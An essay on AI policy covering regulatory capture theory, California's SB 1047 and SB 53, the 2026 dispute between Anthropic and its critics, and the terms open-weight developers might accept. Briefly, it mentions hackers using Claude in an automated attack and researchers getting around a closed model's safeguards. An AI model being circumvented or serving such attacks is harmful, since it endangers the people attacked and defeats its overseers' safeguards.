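The question of who gains is the hardest, because even a worthwhile pause would save its members money. They could make their motives more credible by spending the savings on safety research, publishing the accounts, and promising not to raise prices during the pause. If a lab pauses its most profitable work while a competitor outside the agreement catches up, that is stronger evidence of sincerity than any essay.

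Membership has to be open in practice as well as on paper. A rule that every member must employ a large security team would keep out most universities and startups. An open-weight developer should be able to qualify by testing a model thoroughly before release. Some models may be too dangerous to publish, but the members should have to show this for each kind of danger, because a blanket ban on publishing would also remove some of their cheapest competitors.

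Verification was the strongest part of Amodei's September plan, because it gave outsiders access to training as well as to finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators invited by a company can report what they see, but the company decides what to do about it and could choose not to invite them back. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, so outsiders could at least start to learn how much such evaluators can find.

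An end date protects customers by keeping a temporary measure from becoming permanent. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. The ceiling Altman and Brockman proposed has no fixed end, because each limit leads to another. It could still be a real safety agreement if someone other than the labs judged the safeguards, published the reasons and had to decide within a set time. Otherwise a company with a better and safer model might have to wait indefinitely for its competitors to let it proceed.

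## When safety rules amount to regulatory capture

Companies that agree to slow down cannot stop an outsider from overtaking them, but a government can. Companies that want protection from competitors may therefore do better to ask for a law than to form a cartel, which is usually illegal in the United States. Regulatory capture works through the law, so the companies that benefit are acting legally, and the rules also bind competitors who never agreed to them.

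### Stigler's theory and the burden of proof

The economist George Stigler gave the idea of regulatory capture its best-known form in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he wrote that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ..." He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

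Stigler explained why an industry with political influence usually asks for rules instead of money. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But existing refiners would have had to share the cash with anyone who opened a new refinery. Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. The agency that regulated American airlines, for instance, had not admitted any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

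Industries also use the state to restrict substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the difference is hard to explain except as protection for the railroads.

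Stigler thought that one could usually infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that almost every rule makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They argue that anyone who calls a rule captured must give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

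Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. If an industry has bent a rule but the public is still better off with it than without it, the capture is weak, and the remedy is to repair the rule. Only strong capture, where the public would be better off without the rule, justifies scrapping or completely replacing it. An industry can also capture policy by weakening rules rather than acquiring them. They call this corrosive capture and think it accounts for most of the plausible cases in recent decades.

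### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

Sincere people often want the same rule as people who will profit from it. Bruce Yandle, then the executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with an example from the American South. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they then had the Sunday customers to themselves. According to Yandle, officials were content too, because the laws were easy to administer.

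The theory leaves open whether the Baptists were right about drinking. In AI, a biologist who fears an engineered pandemic and a lab that wants fewer competitors could back the same bill, and the lab's motives would have no bearing on how likely the pandemic is. A company can also be both Baptist and bootlegger, and its staff may not know which motive is stronger.

Yandle found that regulators like simple, uniform rules, which are cheap to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw its models would fit that preference, but it would prevent developers from publishing weights, because they could not withdraw copies that others had downloaded.

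A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Predatory pricing loses money at once for profits that may never come, whereas raising rivals' costs can pay immediately, even if no competitor leaves the market. Competitors with higher costs sell less or charge more, which lets the large company raise its own price. The paper's examples include mandatory product standards, which can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that promotes them. In the paper's model, the strategy pays if it raises the price the large company can charge by more than it raises the company's average cost.

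### A rule that costs $10 million

Suppose that a safety law costs every AI developer $10 million a year for testing, lawyers and paperwork, whatever its size. For a market leader with $50 billion in revenue, that is 0.02 percent:

$10 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.0002 = 0.02%

For a startup with $20 million in revenue, the same $10 million is half its revenue. If the law reduced competition enough for the leader to raise its prices by 0.1 percent without losing sales, the leader would collect an extra $50 million, leaving it with a $40 million gain after the $10 million cost.

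An exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue removes the worst of the problem.

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of the law without an exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Large challenger | $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Company just over the line | $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| Startup | $20 million | 50% | 0% |

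The burden is now heaviest on companies that have just outgrown the exemption. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue would have to add another $50 million in revenue to make up for losing the exemption. But a cost of 2 percent of revenue rarely ruins a company, and a legislature could phase in the duties.

Even a law with drawbacks like these can be worth having. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: the requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective favors large drugmakers, and the 2010 American banking reforms led many small banks to close. Peltzman doesn't conclude that the public would be better off with untested drugs.

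An exemption for small companies doesn't prove that a law is free of regulatory capture. Stigler expected small companies to do fairly well under captured regulation, because they have votes and sympathetic legislators. When the government handed out rights to import oil in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest got 3.8 percent. The scheme still protected the whole industry at consumers' expense.

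The example probably overstates what a market leader gains from burdening startups. A company with $20 million in revenue does little to hold down the prices of a company with $50 billion. Other large labs and strong open-weight models do hold them down. A leader that wanted to raise its prices would gain much more from a rule that kept open-weight models off the market.

### Duties that no open developer can meet

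An exemption for small developers does not help large ones that publish weights if a law requires them to monitor users or recall models. Meta and Alibaba earn far more than $500 million a year, so a law with that threshold would cover them. They could pay to test a model before release, but no amount of money would let them monitor the people who have downloaded it, or recall it. They could comply only by no longer publishing weights. A law can therefore set the same requirements for open and closed models and still effectively ban open ones.

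The exemption would also fail to protect the models that matter most to someone who wants open weights as a check on powerful labs. Small developers could keep publishing small models, which nobody was trying to stop, but the duties would begin to apply once an open model was good enough to replace a leading closed one.

Such a duty may still be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. It looks suspicious when it also covers harmless models, because a legislature worried about dangerous ones could ban the release of only those that fail a test. Brookings adds that rules favoring closed systems would make it easier for the few companies left in control to capture the next set of rules.

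### The accusation from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of the leading lab, suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. He said the rules should not burden small companies or open-source projects, but he was still asking the government to decide who could compete with him. The following month, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open source. Andreessen argued that bootleggers use Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right. He also had money at stake, because his firm invests in AI startups.

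That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. He predicted that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI. Meta was then the leading American publisher of open weights.

The first big test was SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other disasters. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, called it the best "light-touch bill" anyone was going to get. Andreessen's firm and LeCun opposed it as a threat to startups and open source.

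But Meta, Google and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it covered only the largest models and so might give the public a false sense of security. The opposition from most of the leading labs suggests that the bill was not their attempt to capture regulation. Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture would fit that opposition at least as well, although the companies may have sincerely thought the bill was bad.

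Later accusations focused on Anthropic. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws. A month later, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude in a largely automated attack. LeCun replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were using dubious studies to scare the public, so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

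### The exchange of July and August 2026

Kimi K3 revived the argument that safety rules can amount to regulatory capture. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported in July 2026 that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open weights, and that closed labs stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller compared Amodei to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs. He argued that only rich companies could afford independent tests, and that a ten-person startup could not cope with complex rules.

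Amodei answered a few days later in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never sought a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. Barring American companies from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition, he pointed out, but it would not stop criminals or a foreign army. He asked for three other measures:

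1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese labs build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, while less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities, should be exempt.

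The dispute resumed in August on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said there that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense," according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture.

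In his reply, Amodei rejected the choice between spreading AI widely and letting regulation concentrate it in a few companies. He argued that a fair institution can take power away from individuals, just as a court protects a vulnerable person better than a mob does. He also wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow leading labs and help smaller competitors. It favors stricter testing for frontier models than for those behind them. Under the pacing it prefers, only work on the very best models would slow down, so challengers, including developers of open weights, could catch up.

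Sacks compared the agency Amodei wanted to a DMV, the state office where Americans wait in line for a driver's license. He argued that models would wait for approval while China went ahead without such limits. He wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while his own side thinks it is too powerful to centralize. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He granted that large chains probably find it easier to comply, but said the public is better off with food safety rules.

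The restaurant comparison answers Sacks's point about startups, because a small restaurant can keep its kitchen clean as well as a chain can. It doesn't help much with open weights. If a rule requires developers to monitor their users, an open-weight developer will find it hard to comply, because people can run the model on their own computers.

### What the California laws say

Amodei cited as evidence California's SB 1047 and its milder successor, SB 53, which became law in September 2025. He wrote that both "completely exempt" companies below a certain level of revenue or training cost. This is roughly right about SB 1047 but wrong about SB 53.

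Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (multiplications and additions), including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. According to AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025*, the $500 million in annual revenue that Amodei mentioned only separates "large" frontier developers from the rest. A smaller developer above the compute threshold still has to publish a short report with each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has to alert the authorities within 24 hours.

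Large developers must also publish a detailed plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* finds that most of the law's obligations apply only to large developers. Amodei's mistake is therefore fairly small. The report required of everyone covers things like the model's release date, languages and intended uses, which a company able to afford 10^26 operations can easily write down.

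SB 1047 had no revenue test. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A startup with no revenue could have crossed that line with enough money from investors. The bill also covered companies that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model, if they used enough compute, and Mowshowitz notes that it applied to operators of very large computing clusters. Amodei wrote that the threshold was lower than SB 53's and that Anthropic had objected to this, but SB 53's figure is a company's yearly revenue, while SB 1047's was the cost of training a single model.

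Both measures could have missed Kimi K3. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so Moonshot would have reached the threshold at about 160 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion × 160 trillion ≈ 10^26

Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Training K3 on that much text would have taken less than a quarter of the threshold compute, though later reinforcement learning could have added a lot. Someone trying to suppress the leading open-weight model would be unlikely to choose a threshold this high, which may also be too high to do much for that model's safety.

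An open-weight developer can comply with SB 53. The law requires large developers to describe how they secure *unreleased* weights, so it doesn't treat publication as a security failure. Developers have to report an incident only after they discover it. SB 1047 was harder on open weights, though less so than many critics feared. It required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled. A committee of the California State Assembly wrote that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch." *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by the bill's supporters, assured developers that they could publish a covered model after testing it.

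The bill's duty of reasonable care extended to altered copies of a model. Before publishing weights, a developer would have had to consider what strangers might do by fine-tuning them, and hold the model back if the risk of mass casualties or similar harm was unreasonable. A closed lab would have had the same duty, but it could limit who fine-tuned its model and monitor what they did. The bill would therefore have put a heavier burden on open developers. However, the labs that stood to benefit worked hard to defeat it, which suggests that it was not regulatory capture.

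California's exemptions could also shrink. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's definitions, and the law says that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation. Supporters of open weights can reasonably worry about what a later legislature will add, but it would be unfair to describe those additions as part of the law Anthropic supported.

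### Who profits and who persuades

Amodei's claim that his proposals burden the leaders fits testing and pacing much better than his other two measures, chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Chip controls mainly hurt Chinese developers, who publish most of the strongest open models, and American chipmakers, who lose customers. A crackdown on distillation hurts companies that learn from Anthropic's models. Both measures weaken Anthropic's competitors while requiring little of Anthropic. They may still be good policy, since a government has its own reasons to keep advanced chips from a rival army. But judged only by whom the measures burden, chip controls resemble regulatory capture more than the testing rule that Sacks calls a DMV does.

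Some supporters of open weights also stand to profit from the policy they favor. Chip sellers and cloud companies benefit when models are free because more people then pay for the hardware to run them. Meta can use open releases to weaken labs that sell access. These interests don't refute the case for open weights any more than Anthropic's interests refute the case for testing. Anyone who dismisses one side's arguments because it would profit has to dismiss the other side's too.

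The closed labs also don't all want the same thing. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed different versions of a safety bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic's version required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI's did neither. A critic could see Anthropic's choice as an attempt to raise its rivals' costs and OpenAI's as an attempt to weaken regulation. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of intent because a suspicious enough critic can find capture in any position a company takes.

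*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect regulatory capture in the AI industry, since the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies have most of the resources. When Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in 2024, the experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, none at all, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others.

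Industry could capture a regulator by burying it in technical information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, comparing the sources that different kinds of commenters cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper found little sign that public comments alone let industry capture the process.

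The word "alone" matters, because companies can also meet officials in private, pay for research or hire former regulators. The study measured what commenters supplied, and couldn't show whose comments changed a rule. Tran and colleagues cite some earlier work that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that when agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

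Industry can also influence the experts whom officials consult. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a well-known article that called for basing AI policy on evidence. Five of its 17 authors had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. They included Meta's vice president for AI research and co-founders of Databricks and of Together.ai, which hosts open models. Undisclosed interests are a problem whatever the authors believed, and several of these interests favored open weights.

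### Testing before release and a safe harbor

Four signs help distinguish capture from protection: who drafted a rule, whom it binds, whether an open-weight developer can comply with it, and whether its sponsor also bears compliance costs. None is decisive alone. Companies often help draft good rules because they understand the technology, and a sponsor may gladly accept costs that hurt its competitors more. The third sign matters most for open weights, because a duty that nobody can fulfill after a model's weights are released has the same effect as a ban on releasing them.

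| Proposal | Who drafted it | Whom it binds | Can an open developer comply? | Does its sponsor pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A state senator, with advocacy groups | Developers of very expensive models | Yes, if foreseeable alterations are safe enough | The groups don't, and most leading labs opposed it |
| SB 53 | The same senator, drawing on an expert report | Mostly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Yes | Anthropic, a supporter, has to meet every duty |
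| Mandatory testing | Anthropic, in its version | Models above a compute threshold | Yes before release, but two clauses need care | Yes, though it can easily afford to |
| Chip controls | The government, with Anthropic's support | Chipmakers and Chinese buyers | Yes, with fewer chips | Hardly |
| Antitrust safe harbor in return for open releases | A think tank | Labs that choose to take part | Yes | The labs would, the think tank wouldn't |

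Anthropic published its own testing bill in June and promised to back it with substantial funding, which is what someone worried about capture would look for. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the plan to how the government certifies airplanes. A government agency or an approved private organization would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also wants safeguards against political favoritism and wants the government's power limited to those four dangers.

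Two parts of the plan could shut out open weights, depending on the wording. Amodei writes that the authorities should be able to block *or reverse* a release, but nobody can reverse the release of weights. He also wants advanced developers to protect their weights from theft. If that duty continued after a model had passed its tests, publishing the weights would violate it. A law can easily avoid this by protecting only unreleased weights, as SB 53 does. A legislature could likewise require a final decision on an open model before publication, and demand stronger evidence of safety because the release could not be reversed.

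How the tests treat safeguards could matter even more. An examiner should test an open model with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. But users may also get around a closed model's safeguards, as Amazon's researchers showed with Claude Fable 5. Testing a closed model with its safeguards in place, without trying to get around them, would therefore give it an unfair advantage. Examiners would need to attack those safeguards as hard as they try to retrain an open model. An open model might still fail where an equally capable closed one passed, but the result would then reflect a real difference in risk.

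Governments could pay for the tests, so that the cost no longer depended on a developer's size. A deadline for finishing them would address Sacks's complaint about queues, which is serious for small developers because a startup with a single product may earn nothing while it waits, whereas a large lab can keep selling its previous model. With these changes, mandatory testing would protect the public without helping closed labs much. Otherwise, it could become weak capture, a useful rule that also keeps out some safe competitors.

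A safe harbor, which shields a company from legal liability if it meets certain conditions, works in the opposite direction. In October, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed one in Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Leading labs want antitrust protection so they can cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation. They would get it if they published capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The labs currently keep even their old models closed, partly because they fear distillation, so developers who want to plan ahead tend to choose Chinese models.

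This would require the labs to give up something they value in return for their privilege, which few proposals for an exemption do. But a lab could try to meet its obligation with mediocre models, so somebody independent would have to decide what counts as capable. The schedule would also create pressure to approve a model that was not quite safe enough. Free models from the richest labs could ruin American startups whose business is building open ones. Cloud companies would gain a steady supply of models to host, which would make them bootleggers in Yandle's sense, since they would profit from a rule justified on other grounds.

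A legislature could instead offer a safe harbor to open-weight developers. A developer whose model passed the tests would not be liable if a stranger later altered a copy and did harm with it. This would remove a risk that a small company can't control or insure against, and give it a reason to accept testing. But it would leave some victims with nobody to sue except a criminal they might never find, and Meta and Nvidia could benefit most. A developer should therefore lose this protection if it hid a known danger or cheated on the tests, and the largest developers, open and closed, could pay into a fund to compensate victims.

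## Why supporters of open weights refuse some agreements and join others

A safe harbor offers open-weight developers less legal risk in return for accepting safety rules. This may attract some companies, but some supporters of open weights would refuse even a generous offer. They think too few people control AI already, and that an agreement among the leading closed labs makes this worse.

### How the argument leads to refusal

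Competing labs limit one another's power to some extent, because a customer whom one lab turns away can try the others. If the labs agree on what to withhold, they will all turn that customer away. Someone who accepts the anti-concentration argument therefore sees the agreement itself as a harm, even if every term in it is sensible.

In July 2026, Axios found that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis broadly agreed on a rough plan for regulation. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a body that could limit access to the most dangerous ones. People who mainly fear the models can welcome this, since rivals seldom agree to restrict themselves, but those who are more afraid of the labs see them losing the disagreement that was one of the few checks on their power.

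Assurances from the labs do little to ease this worry, because labs that promise to use their joint power only against dangerous models could still use it in other ways. In his October lecture, Lambert asked, "How can we trust one group to govern this technology safely?" More promises from the same group can't answer that question, but a contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be a better answer, because it would take away some of the group's power.

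Paying open developers to join has a similar problem. Suppose the closed labs gave an open developer $1 billion to join a pause and stop publishing weights. The money would make up for the developer's lost sales, but it wouldn't help the hospitals, universities and companies that had planned to use its next model. They would have one fewer supplier that didn't need the labs' approval. Spending the $1 billion on chips for a research commons like the one Andy Konwinski proposes would address the objection better.

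Open developers who refuse to join an agreement also risk having to obey rules they had no part in writing. The leading labs can reach one without them, and a government can then turn the agreement's terms into law. Refusal makes the most sense when the agreement can't work without open developers, or when their signatures would mainly make it look fair.

### Openness as a means and as a duty

People support open weights for different reasons. Lambert traces two traditions in software. The Free Software Foundation, founded in 1985, took the ethical position that users should control their own computing and be free to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, pass it on, and share their changes. The Open Source Initiative, founded in 1998, made the practical case that openness is a better way to build software. Lambert also lists four motives for wanting open AI models: commercial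 advantage, scientific progress, preventing concentrated power, and freedom.

Some supporters of open weights, such as Konwinski with his research commons, treat openness as a means of preventing concentrated power. They would have no reason to insist on open weights if another arrangement limited the labs' power equally well.

Others think people have a right to run and change the software they depend on, or that developers have a duty to publish what they build. They don't see a well-run regulator as a substitute for publication. They can still allow exceptions, such as for a model that could help start a pandemic, but they want a reason for each exception, and they don't count a vote among companies as a reason.

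A hypothetical offer shows how the two views differ. Suppose five closed labs invite five open-weight developers to join a one-year pause in training more capable models. Each company has one vote, and extending the pause takes six, so the closed labs can't extend it alone.

Someone who supports openness as a means of preventing concentrated power would take this offer seriously. It gives open developers a veto over extensions, which they don't have when the closed labs make a deal without them. But it only raises the number of companies in charge from five to ten, and nobody outside those companies has a vote. The supporter would also ask whether the closed labs may keep using their best unreleased models during the pause. If so, open developers would be helping to preserve the closed labs' lead. The supporter could well accept if the agreement included an outside inspector and a limit on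 this internal use.

Whether someone who believes in a right or a duty would join depends on what the pause forbids. If it only stops training, they could accept it, because people can keep running and changing the models they have, and a developer that builds nothing new has nothing new to publish. If it also stops members from publishing models they have already trained, they would refuse even if members had equal votes, because five open developers can't give up a freedom that belongs to all their users. Someone who thinks everyone also has a right to build AI would refuse both versions.

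Many people hold a mix of these views, and the managers of an open-weights developer may hold neither. The managers' decisions about real agreements are still worth comparing with the reasoning.

### Seoul and Brussels

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organizations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Meta and the French developer Mistral, both known for open weights, as well as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

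The companies promised to assess their frontier models for severe risks, decide which risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. The most demanding commitment is not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company can't keep the risks below its thresholds. Meta and Mistral therefore accepted that some models should not be released, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute duty to publish models.

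But the commitments left open developers much freedom. Each company set its own thresholds, with advice from governments where appropriate, so no competitor could block its releases. The security promises covered "unreleased" weights, so publishing a model didn't break them. The signatories' stated shared aim was to further "safe and trustworthy AI," and a supporter of open weights could agree to that without giving the closed labs any new power.

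A year later, Mistral signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Meta chose not to. Signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory, by following the code. Other companies have to show it another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty. It lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

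*Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explaining the company's refusal. He said that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act." He also argued that it would hold back frontier models in Europe and the European companies that wanted to build on them. Kaplan was objecting to the regulator's reach, and he did not accuse the closed labs of using the code to gain power.

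The Commission had said that companies could opt out of individual chapters of the code, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta could have done the same if it had objected only to the other two chapters.

Mistral signed the code even though it had recently joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. After the Commission declined, signing had obvious advantages for a company based in France because it made compliance easier. Meta and Mistral both develop open weights, but only Mistral signed, so a commitment to openness can't by itself explain either decision.

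### Pacing, audits and an alliance of open developers

When employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, some of Meta's staff signed it too. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) preserved a copy of the list from the day it came out. Of its 1,134 signatories, 62 (about 5 percent) worked at Meta. They included Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist; Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research; and Summer Yue, the director of alignment and risk.

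Song signed out of concern for computer security. She cited tests in which AI agents found and exploited real software flaws, and warned that without proper safeguards such agents could enable massive attacks, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Other signatories had different reasons. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools would not become excessive.

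The Meta employees signed as individuals and asked only for the ability to slow down later, so their signatures don't conflict with Mark Zuckerberg's refusal to join the labs' own effort to slow down. The signatures do show that people at a company that publishes weights can want a way to slow AI development. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said it hoped to build the tools with the government, other labs "and the open-source community." An open developer that wanted a say in the tools could press OpenAI to act on that statement.

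Meta as a company joined a different agreement on September 29, 2026, when it signed a White House accord with Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for all AI. President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

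In December the White House set deadlines for these duties. The six companies must hire outside auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

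Zuckerberg said he joined the accord because the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The same reason would apply equally to a pause, which he rejected. The agreements differ in who gains control over Meta. Under the accord, an auditor can criticize how Meta tests a model, but competitors can't decide how fast the company may improve. The accord could become more demanding, though, because the White House is considering making it legally binding.

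Nvidia, which makes chips and publishes open models, started its own agreement, the Open Secure AI Alliance, two months before it signed the accord. Members include Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, IBM and Musk's SpaceXAI, but Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not among the founding partners. The members build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, and cites Hugging Face's experience. It also warns that blanket restrictions on open frontier models could concentrate power in "a few closed providers." The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, gave similar reasons for joining. Its *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) stressed giving defenders more visibility and control.

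By August 4 the alliance had more than 120 members, and a working group was drafting rules for sharing information about accidents. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes the plan, under which companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The organizers would warn anyone affected, look for safeguards that kept failing, and publish recommendations. Like the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, the plan involves only steps that an open developer can still take after a release.

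The alliance also asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities," which would help Nvidia sell chips.

### Principle and profit

Each company's decisions fit both a principled story and a commercial one.

| Decision | What a principled supporter of openness could say | What a shareholder could say |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and Mistral sign in Seoul | Each developer still decides about its own releases | The promises cost little |
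| Meta refuses the EU code | Vague duties would deter people from building on open models | Meta avoids extra duties in Europe |
| Mistral signs the EU code | Public rules bind the closed labs as well | Mistral gets less paperwork in its home market |
| Meta and Nvidia sign the White House accord | Audits don't stop anyone from publishing weights | The companies stay on good terms with the government |
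| Nvidia starts the alliance | Defenders need models they control | More open models mean more demand for chips |

Platformer found the same pattern in Zuckerberg's AI manifesto. Legal protection for distillation, for instance, would help outsiders learn from the leading labs and also let Meta train its models on those labs' work. Limits on chip exports would help Meta's open models compete with Chinese ones.

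Separating principle from commercial interest would require a case where acting on the principle costs a company money, such as Meta publishing its best model while ahead of every competitor, or Nvidia backing a fair agreement that greatly reduced chip sales. The closest test so far is Meta's retreat from open releases after 2024, which suggests that its support for openness depended on its business, though the company may also have come to take the risks more seriously.

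Even a clear answer about Meta would reveal little about other supporters of open weights. Researchers who want to study a model, or city officials who want to run their own, may sincerely fear concentrated power and never be invited to a summit, so their objection has to be judged on its merits.

### Terms that would answer the objection

People who treat openness as a means can say what would make an agreement acceptable. Seven terms would cover most of their concerns:

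1. Duties begin only at the frontier, so that universities, startups and hobbyists can work freely.
2. Any developer that meets the safety criteria can join, including one that publishes weights.
3. Someone whom the members can't dismiss checks that they comply.
4. The agreement's governing body publishes reasons for its decisions, so that a developer can contest them.
5. Restrictions end on a fixed date unless the body makes a new case for them.
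6. Members accept limits on their own power. They may not, for example, freely use a model internally that they consider too dangerous for anyone else.
7. Independent researchers get access to the members' closed models.

The sixth term matters most to the anti-concentration argument. Without it, an agreement could stop outsiders from publishing a powerful hacking model while a member used a better one to search its competitors' software for flaws. The seventh term makes up for some of what researchers lose when weights stay private.

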